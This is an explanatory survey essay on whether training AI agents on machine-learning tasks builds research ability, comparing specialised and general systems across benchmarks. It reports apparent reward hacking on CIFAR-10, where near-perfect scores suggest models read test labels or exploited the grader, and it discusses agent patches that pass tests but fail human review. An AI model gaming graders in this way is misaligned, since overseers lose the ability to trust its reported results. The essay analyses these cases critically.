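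OpenAI's GPT-5 lists 1,000 machine-learning topics. For each one, it describes a task and proposes a dataset, and the software searches for the closest match on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. If a task needs data and the software finds no match, it drops the task. GPT-5 then writes the starter code and the grader, and a GPT-5 agent tries the task. If something breaks, the software either sends the error to GPT-5 to fix or has it write the code again, and stops after a fixed number of tries. This process left about 500 tasks in the first version and 555 in the later one.

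GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, which gave about 34,000 usable recordings. Cai and Behl trained smaller models to imitate these recordings, without reinforcement learning. The later version keeps only the roughly 17,000 attempts that beat the starter code, because training on these worked better than including weaker ones.

Cai and Behl tested the models on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine-learning tasks. In March 2026 they reported relative gains of 9% for Qwen3-4B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. MLGym combines scores in different units into a single number that can exceed 1, so differences in that number are not percentage points. In the later version, a 14-billion-parameter model goes from 1.0555 to 1.1297, which they report as a gain of 7.0%. That version also gives more cautious averages over three runs, with gains of 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion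 and 5.9% for the 14-billion.

Only 6 of the 555 practice tasks were even moderately similar to a test task in MLGym, but the practice tasks used the same format, commands and rules for submitting work. This shared setup matters because much of the gain came from finishing tasks at all. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model produced no valid answer in any of its three runs of a task on recognising clothes, and afterwards it produced one in all three. Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 83% to 54%.

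Some of the scores look too good. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models each completed two of three runs after training and averaged 0.667, with the failed run counting as zero. The completed runs must therefore have been almost exactly 100% accurate, which even the best published image classifiers don't achieve. The models may have found the test labels or exploited the grader in another way, in which case part of the overall gain is reward hacking.

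Models of all three sizes also scored higher on a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, so familiarity with MLGym's format can't fully explain the gains. GPT-5 limits what the smaller models can learn this way, because the collection excludes any task that GPT-5 can't solve.

### Agents that improve other models

Two further systems come closer to the idea of AI that builds AI, but they provide much weaker evidence about training on research tasks.

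*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing model as the research agent without training it further, and gives it written procedures and tools for preparing data, training a small model, evaluating that model and planning the next experiment. The agent has ten hours and one chip to improve a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The benchmark, PostTrainBench, repeats this task for four small models and seven target tests, which include mathematics, coding and health questions.

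The small models average 7.5 points before the agent starts. GPT-5.4 raised this to 23.2 with ordinary command-line tools and to 26.9 with the written procedures. The cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 12.1 and 19.6, respectively. The developers' own finished versions average 51.1, though the developers had far more than ten hours and one chip. Yu and colleagues found that smaller models did poorly as agents. A strong general model can thus do some of this work with good instructions, and the instructions contain the kind of human expertise that Sutton expects learning to replace.

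In *AutoResearch-RL*, by contrast, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) claim to train the agent. They describe an agent that edits one program for training a language model, runs it for five minutes and receives a reward when prediction error falls. They measure the error in bits per byte, which is the pretraining error −log₂ *p* summed over all tokens and divided by the number of bytes of text.

A human-designed starting program scored 2.847. After a night of about 100 experiments, the trained agent lowered this to 2.681, compared with 2.734 for GPT-4o without further training and 2.791 for random changes to the settings. After a week and 2,147 experiments, it reached 2.608. The system also saves some time by predicting each run's final error from its first minutes and stopping unpromising runs early.

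There are good reasons to doubt these results. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic has not released that model's parameters. They also list "Claude AI" as an author employed by DeepMind, although Anthropic makes Claude. Their formal definition of the reward has the wrong sign, so it would punish improvements, although their step-by-step procedure has the right one. Even if the numbers are accurate, they come from a single program with no unseen tasks, and the comparison with GPT-4o does not separate the effect of training from the difference between the two models.

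### Comparison with larger general models

Training on machine-learning tasks has let a small model catch up with larger general models on unseen competitions, but not clearly overtake them. Du and colleagues' trained model won medals in 72.7% of the MLE-Bench Lite competitions. In the same harness, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 also won medals in 72.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 77.3%, a difference of one medal. Du and colleagues evaluated each of the larger models only once, and the comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

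General models can also improve at this work without any change to their parameters. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 builds a collection of written skills as it works on competitions. Over several phases, it won medals in 17 of 22 competitions (77.3%), with 12 hours for each.

Supporters of the narrow route can point out that training on a few hundred tasks made a small model perform as well as a much larger one. Such training is therefore useful even to a company that already has a strong general model, since a small model is cheaper to run. Supporters of the general route can answer that the larger models did as well without Du and colleagues' training, and that two larger general models produced the recordings from which the small one learned most. But outsiders don't know how much the larger models were trained on similar tasks before their release,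 so their scores aren't a pure measure of general capability.

Newer starting models also raise scores quickly. After practice, Zhou and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model won 27.3% of medals. Du and colleagues started with a slightly larger model from a later generation, which won 37.9% before they trained it. It had a different harness and could take far more steps on each task, so the model alone may not explain the difference. The most informative experiment would give the same practice to the strongest general models and measure the gain. These studies don't include that experiment, leaving it to the companies that own those models.

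The table gives the main result of each study. Medal rates are for MLE-Bench Lite.

| Study | Starting model | Practice tasks | Comparison and result | Were the test tasks held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 12 Kaggle competitions, with a separate model for each | 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters | 848 synthetic tasks | Medals rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, 18.2% to 22.7% and 13.6% to 27.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 31.8% | Yes |
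| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 288 Kaggle tasks, plus scientific tasks | Medals rose from 37.9% to 72.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol won 77.3% | Yes |
| Cai and Behl | Qwen3 with 4, 8 and, later, 14 billion parameters | About 500 synthetic tasks, later 555 | Relative gains of 9% and 12% over the starting models, later 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% | Yes, but in the same format |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None, because the agent's parameters don't change | Written procedures raised scores from 23.2 to 26.9 and from 12.1 to 19.6; developers' own versions scored 51.1 | Not applicable |
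| Jain and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, by their account | One training program | 2.681 bits per byte, against 2.734 for GPT-4o without training | No |

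## Does training on some tasks carry over to others?

The agents in the Kaggle studies improved on competitions they had never seen, but these came with data, a question and a score, like the ones they had practiced on. To find out whether skills carry over to less similar tasks, researchers have trained models in one subject and tested them in another. Most of these experiments use problems with short answers, so they bear on AI research only by analogy.

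### Training in one domain and testing in another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on six domains: mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. An automatic check scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For each model size, they trained one copy per domain on 3,000 problems from that domain, and another copy on all 18,000 problems. They then tested every copy on all six domains.

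The model improved readily at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on other subjects, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only after training on those kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science. Training on almost any subject may bring out those skills, while the model still has to learn the ones that are rarer in the text. This remains a hypothesis because Alibaba has not published the model's pretraining data.

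Practice in other domains helped less as the tasks got harder. It helped with easier mathematics and programming, much less with AIME questions and recent contest problems, and hardly at all with the hardest puzzles. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics practice problems, the smaller model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

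The copy trained on all the domains usually matched or beat the copy trained only on the tested domain. Both were trained on the same 3,000 problems from that domain, so adding 15,000 problems from other domains usually did no harm and sometimes helped. This favours training on a broad mix, though it doesn't show that the mix can leave out the domain a company cares about.

Cheng and colleagues then trained on their full collection of 92,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, 7.9 points above the best of three similar models trained mainly on mathematics or science. It solved 39% of a set of logic puzzles, while the others solved at most 1%. But one of the mathematics specialists scored 87% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 77% for the broad model. Most of the 17 tests came from domains that only the broad model had been trained on. On the two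 tests from outside the six training domains, the smaller broad model scored slightly below its best rival, and the larger one scored above.

### New skills or old ones?

Even a real improvement may not be a new skill. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics after training with random or wrong rewards, which can't have taught them any mathematics. One way to look for skills that a model already has is to give it many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

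1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 64, the chance of at least one success is about 73%, so a model that nearly always fails on one attempt may still have the skill. On the AIME questions, the smaller trained model beat its starting model when each had one attempt, but the starting model caught up when each had 64. On the logic puzzles, training let the model solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. Practice therefore seems to make existing skills more reliable in some domains and add new ones in others.

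Either kind of improvement would be useful to a company. But when training on tasks only brings out skills the model already has, pretraining limits how much that training can achieve.

Studies from 2026 confirm that transfer is uneven, though they disagree about where it is strong. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates lower bounds on accuracy in mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Training on one domain raised the bound for another in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, general reasoning most of all, but training on the other domains left the bound for mathematics about the same or lowered it. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found mathematics among the easiest domains to improve by training on others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026)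 also reports that transfer depends sharply on the training domain. It proposes estimating, during training, which domain's next update would help the others most, and training on that one. A company could choose among machine-learning tasks in the same way.

Training on one narrow task can improve performance on other tasks in the same subject. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model only to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on general mathematics. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after training to imitate worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Most of the first gain came from learning to put answers in the expected format, so the later 10-point gain is better evidence of transfer.

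*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has the most discouraging result for training only on existing machine-learning tasks. It varies the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. The reward comes either from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a network that estimates how good an answer is. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved models' mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But models got better at open-ended questions only with a reward model, and more so when the training prompts were open-ended. With automatic checks, the gains levelled off whatever the prompts.

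Choosing a research question is more like an open-ended task than like solving an equation, so this result suggests that scored problems alone won't teach research taste. But the experiments used small models that gave one answer at a time, so they don't test whether a long task such as a speed contest teaches more judgement.

### Specialised and general systems in the same contest

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a system that engineers specialised by hand for programming contests with a later, more general one. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, from the general reasoning model o1 to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The company gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a strategy for the contest. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi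 wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on 256 invented inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

The table shows ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra practice on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
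| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, with no hand-designed strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 for competitive programming raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points. Extra training added 134 of those points, and rules that people wrote for choosing among the model's programs added the other 407. OpenAI's next general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher without those rules. On the IOI problems, where a gold medal took about 360 points, the specialised model, o1-ioi, scored 213 and o3 scored about 396. During training, o3 developed its own way of checking its work, which replaced part of what the engineers had designed. It often wrote a slow, simple program and compared its answers with those of a faster one.

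The comparison illustrates Sutton's argument about hand-designed strategies well, but it gives much less evidence about which tasks to train on. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1 but does not report how much of it was on programming problems. "General" here means that the model has no hand-designed contest strategy, and it may still have been trained on thousands of contest problems.

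Specialising still helps anyone who can't wait for the next general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a hand-designed method of grouping and ranking programs to get a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 from gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further, tailoring imitation, reinforcement learning and repeated correction to contest programming.

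Mathematics followed a similar course. Google DeepMind built two specialised systems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof works in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for silver. People had to translate the questions for them, and the journalist Nover noted that the systems had unlimited time, while contestants had 4.5 hours per session. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 and won gold, working in ordinary language within the time limit, as Maginative reported. An OpenAI model got the same score and, according to Willison, solved the same five problems.

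The line between the two kinds of system was blurred in both years. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model built on Gemini's architecture. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* lists this among several changes that raised the system's success rate on 25 years of Olympiad geometry from 54% to 84%. The 2025 Gemini model was a general model with extra practice in mathematics. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, it had trained on many solutions to mathematics problems and received hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. Supporters of practice on top of pretraining and supporters of a weighted mix can both count its result as a success, but the result counts against designing a separate system for each part of a field. Two months later, an advanced version of the same model reached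 gold-medal level at a university programming contest. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) describe this as building directly on the mathematics result.

### A general model connects to a robot

Claude has become better at operating a robot, a skill Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to train. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a four-legged robot to find and fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, which couldn't do the tasks alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the work to Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher only plugging in the laptop and approving its commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team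 with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team.

This is strong evidence that general training can produce a useful skill nobody aimed at, but the robot tasks were closer to the model's training than they might seem. They included connecting to a camera and a laser sensor and writing a program to recognise the ball. All of this is programming, which companies train their models on heavily. The model got the robot behind the ball but could not nudge the ball accurately to its destination, and the experiment didn't require it to develop low-level control of the robot's movements. AI research is also largely programming, so by analogy a general model should pick up experiment code and unfamiliar tools easily. Results are less certain for work that depends on watching a process and correcting it as it goes.

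In *Import AI 466*, Clark compared this result with a report from Sunday, a start-up whose robots fold clothes. Sunday pretrains a large model, then improves it with a small amount of data from its own robots. The company says that as the pretrained model gets stronger, what it learns from this data carries over to homes it has never seen, whereas earlier gains were limited to the place where the data was collected. Sunday has a commercial interest in this claim, but Cheng and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same effect in their larger model, where training on other tasks modestly improved performance on questions about tables. If transfer grows with the strength of the starting model, experiments on small models will underestimate how much training on machine-learning tasks could improve a leading one.

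### Earlier attempts to learn machine learning from small tasks

Researchers were trying to automate parts of machine learning long before language models could write training code. Neural architecture search automates the design of a network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained each proposed network on small photographs and used its accuracy as the reward for the first network. The work took two weeks with 800 chips running at once, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best of the 12,800 designs had an error rate of 3.65%.

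Much of this effort turned out to be unnecessary. Li and Talwalkar (2019, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*) picked designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. Their error rate on the same photographs was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still did better. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019, *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*) tested eight search methods on five datasets and compared each result with the average of a few random designs from the same set of options. The search did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On the standard photographs, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points over random designs, while improvements to the training procedure added more than 3.

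People had chosen the options so well that almost any combination worked, but the search got the credit for the results. Today's research agents can also get credit for people's work when their harness or starter code contains most of the solution. Comparing an agent's results with those from random changes to the same starter code would help show how much the agent contributed.

Learned optimizers came closer to learning a general skill from many tasks. The simplest optimizer changes a network's parameters after each batch of data by the rule

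new parameters = old parameters − *α* × *g*

where *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced *α* × *g* with the output of a neural network that receives the gradient, the progress of the run and other measurements. They trained this network to leave the model it was training with as low an error as possible. No ready-made collection of practice tasks existed, so they generated tasks by combining different kinds of model, datasets and settings. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, meaning months of work by one of Google's AI chips.

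On 83 small test tasks, VeLO always beat Adam, a standard optimizer, even after Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's step size for each task. On about half of them it was more than four times as fast. The advantage faded as tasks became less like the practice:

- VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters. Few of its practice tasks had involved models even 5% of that size.
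- It did worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest it had practised.
- It had trouble extending a finished run, because every practice run had started from random parameters.
- It did poorly at reinforcement learning. With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

VeLO did less well in an independent test by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, which compared it with five standard optimizers, at their default settings, on four larger tasks. VeLO was not consistently better or faster, and its results depended heavily on the number of steps the user specified in advance, although Metz and colleagues had presented it as needing no tuning.

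Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, have since got much further with far less training. They trained an optimizer for 4.5 chip-hours on four tasks with images of 8 × 8 pixels, whereas VeLO's training took nearly 3 million chip-hours on different chips. The new optimizer stayed stable while training a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its own training, and was competitive with Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT contest. They achieved this by leaving less for the optimizer to learn. The user sets the step size, a fixed formula rescales every update, and another step comes directly from Muon. However, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which also uses four tiny image tasks, reports that its optimizers still generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

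These systems resemble the version of the narrow route that trains from scratch. Unlike VeLO, a pretrained language model has been trained on many papers about why large runs fail. But if an AI company trains a model on small experiments to improve its large runs, what the model learns must still carry over to larger models and longer runs, where VeLO failed.

### Where specialised systems stayed ahead

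Some specialised systems still outperform general ones at their task. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The 2020 version learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had determined by experiment. Its designers also built in knowledge about proteins, for instance by having it compare related sequences from different species and keep the distances between parts geometrically consistent. A biologist can use a general language model to run AlphaFold and interpret the results, but would not use the language model to predict the shape itself. However, AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped some of the built-in geometry and covered more kinds of molecules, so AlphaFold's history partly fits Sutton's pattern.

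Chess is a stranger counterexample, since Sutton uses it as evidence for his lesson. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes how Stockfish, a program with a very efficient search, fell behind its rival Leela because people had written Stockfish's rules for judging positions. Leela had learned chess by playing against itself with a large neural network. Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea but trained a network hundreds of times smaller and put it inside their existing search. Stockfish then overtook Leela and has stayed ahead. The small network suits timed games because it can judge many more positions per second than a large one.

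Stockfish shows that the most general system doesn't always win, even when plenty of computation is available. This is consistent with Sutton's advice to use learning and search, since Stockfish still depends on both.

### Which kind of problem is AI research?

Specialized systems seem to do well at chess and protein structure prediction because the domains are closed and feedback is plentiful. Every chess position fits on the same board, and every protein is a sequence of the same 20 or so amino acids, so designers can build the form of the problem into the system. A Mathematical Olympiad question, by contrast, is written in words and may draw on any part of school mathematics. Chess programs can get feedback from an unlimited number of games, and biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures. A fixed goal can't explain the difference, because programming contests and the Olympiad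 have one too, and general models won there.

| Problem | Does every case have the same form? | Is feedback plentiful? | What has worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, from endless games | Stockfish, a specialised program |
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes, from decades of experiments | AlphaFold, a specialised network |
| Programming and mathematics contests | No | Yes for programs, less so for written proofs | General models with extra practice |
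| Connecting to a robot and programming it | No | Yes, since the program works or doesn't | A general model |
| Choosing parameter updates in large training runs | Yes | No, because each full-sized test is expensive | Hand-designed rules, with learned ones now competitive at 1.3 billion parameters |

This pattern rests on few cases and may not hold generally, but it suggests that AI research as a whole belongs with the contests and the robot, and is even less like chess than they are. Its problems come in many forms, its goals can change, and feedback is easy to get only for small experiments. Some parts of it are narrow and have a fixed goal, such as tuning settings or making a given calculation run faster on a chip. Specialised systems may do best at those, but a general agent can use such systems as tools, as a biologist uses AlphaFold.

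Practice on machine-learning tasks may still help, since the general models that won contests had extra practice too, but the choice of tasks matters. If Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, models should improve easily at the parts of AI research that are well covered in papers and public code, perhaps even through practice on other subjects. They would need separate practice for work that is rarely made public, such as organising a training run across thousands of chips. Only companies that carry out such runs have the records needed to build that practice.

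## How well do AI agents do research that has no ready-made score?

If practice on scored tasks teaches a model to do research, agents that do well on such tasks should also do well on open questions. By 2026, agents were beating human experts on some scored research problems, such as improving the training of small language models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave strong agents two questions with no score. The researchers who had set the questions rejected both papers the agents wrote.

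### What research benchmarks score

Several benchmarks from 2026 give agents more freedom than a Kaggle competition does, and Kirgis and colleagues describe three of them in a survey of earlier work. AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks that cover a research project from start to finish, and agents get no starter code. ResearchGym gives an agent the data, test code and baselines (earlier methods to beat) from each of five recent papers, but the agent has to invent its own method without seeing the paper's. In MLS-Bench, an agent improves a small part of an existing system and competes with methods that human experts designed.

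AutoResearchExam, a test from the company Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours to work on each of 29 tasks. They can see their score on one set of data, but their result depends on how quickly they improve on a hidden set. This exposes an agent that has only tuned its method to the data it can see.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What produces the score | What people have already decided |
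|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Complete a research task without starter code | A hidden test for each task | The problem and the measure of success |
| ResearchGym | Invent a method for a recent paper's problem | Test code, which also covers 39 smaller tasks | The problem, the data and the baselines |
| MLS-Bench | Improve one part of a machine-learning system | A comparison with experts' methods | Which part needs improving |
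| AutoResearchExam | Keep improving a method for 24 hours | Hidden data, with credit for speed | The problem and the measure of success |

Agents have performed inconsistently on ResearchGym. In one run, an agent beat the method from a paper that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, highlighted in 2025. Agents rarely did as well in other runs, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were also unreliable.

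A high score on any of these benchmarks would show that an agent can invent methods. It would be a much weaker sign that the agent can decide what evidence would answer a question, or notice that a project should be restarted.

Another approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewing is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

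### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, who include researchers at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, took their questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the submissions had spent months on the questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Four of them also co-authored the study. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

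One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that engineers control by changing the model's parameters. The agent had to propose a method, then test whether the traits could be combined and whether they affected some behaviour it hadn't trained.

The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this loss but not go off for harmless changes, such as a change of scale. The alarm also had to use a feature specific to this kind of model.

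Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate allowance for chips, its own computer and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and check how much time and money it had left. It could also get its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the paper and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

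The team fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end. It did not help with the research itself.

### What the agents could and couldn't do

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by web and email, and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. Of the eleven collaborators who answered when the team asked about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

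The agents' first ideas were also good, and both graders found them similar to their own early approaches. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 ("reject") and the paper on the alarm got a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents began to struggle when they had to judge whether an idea had really failed. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Most of its tests used data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper claiming that no alarm of the requested kind would do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few methods is little evidence that the rest would fail.

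The agent working on personality planned to spend 42 hours exploring, but settled on a method after five. It chose its main traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words. David Africa, who graded this paper, pointed out that the measure might be circular.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

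The agents reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. Africa was interested in the agents' finding that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave much more widely, as training on the answers themselves can.

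To check whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little to test its best one at scale. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it made no new contribution either.

The study's two runs, in two harnesses, don't rule out better results with a better harness. Members of the team presented the study in AI as Normal Technology's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and a reader objected that budgeting, keeping notes and deciding when to stop exploring depend on the harness as well as the model. The team had asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the harness after some trial runs, but this helped little.

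There are other reasons for caution. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had made no progress. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the graders' main complaints were about unsuitable data and conclusions that didn't follow, problems that a blind reviewer would probably have noticed too.

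Another reader of AI as Normal Technology doubted that research starts from a question, since people often can't state the question well until they have done the research. If so, the agents' job was easier than a researcher's because they were given a good question, but also harder because they couldn't change it when they got stuck.

The models in the study are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. The newer models may do better on open questions, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's November test.

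### Could scored practice fix these failures?

Training on ordinary scored tasks could probably correct some of the agents' mistakes. In a training-speed contest, an agent that stops with half its budget unused will usually do worse than one that keeps going, so reinforcement learning should reward persistence. Other mistakes would hardly affect a score.

| Mistake | Would a scored task penalise it? |
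|---|---|
| Stopping with time and money left | Usually, because more attempts tend to raise the score |
| Ignoring limits on length | Yes, because a program can check them |
| Dropping a good idea after a weak test | Sometimes, if the idea would have raised the score |
| Persisting with an approach that has failed | Yes, if a better approach was within reach |
| Choosing data too narrow to support the conclusion | Rarely, because the task supplies the data |
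| Drawing too broad a conclusion | No, because the grader looks only at the result |

Current models still stop work too early, despite the practice they get. On PostTrainBench, which has a numerical score and a time limit, the organisers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it did this.

For the last two mistakes, a company would need a grader that can judge research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might work, since they recognised faults that the agents failed to correct. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study doesn't test whether the reviewers would recognise a good paper. A reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both, and it would be useless for training because every attempt would get the same score.

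Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built a grader for replications of published papers, a kind of research that is hard to score. Their software writes a list of criteria for each paper, and a judge scores the replication against the list. They report that the scores vary little and agree with human assessments. They used the judge's scores as a reward to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs coding agents. Papers leave out many details, so a model that replicates them has to form and test guesses about what the original researchers did.

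This extends direct training well beyond Kaggle competitions, but the published paper still supplies the question and shows what a good answer looks like. For an open question, someone would have to write the criteria before anyone knew the answer.

The shadow evaluations also weaken the case for the general route, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are broadly trained models and their general ability was not enough for these two projects. Outsiders don't know whether the companies also gave the models a lot of practice on scored research tasks. If they did, the results would count against both routes as companies had pursued them by mid-2026.

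### Code that passes its tests

A good score can overstate the quality of work even in programming, where automatic grading works well. METR (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes a project's code to fix a problem, and automatic tests check the result. Maintainers help decide which changes a project accepts. METR asked four of them, from three of the benchmark's projects, to review 296 changes written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

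Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate is

34% / 68% = 50%

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic grader scores. Some rejected changes were only badly written, but others didn't fix the problem or broke different parts of the program.

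METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so a different solution that works can fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

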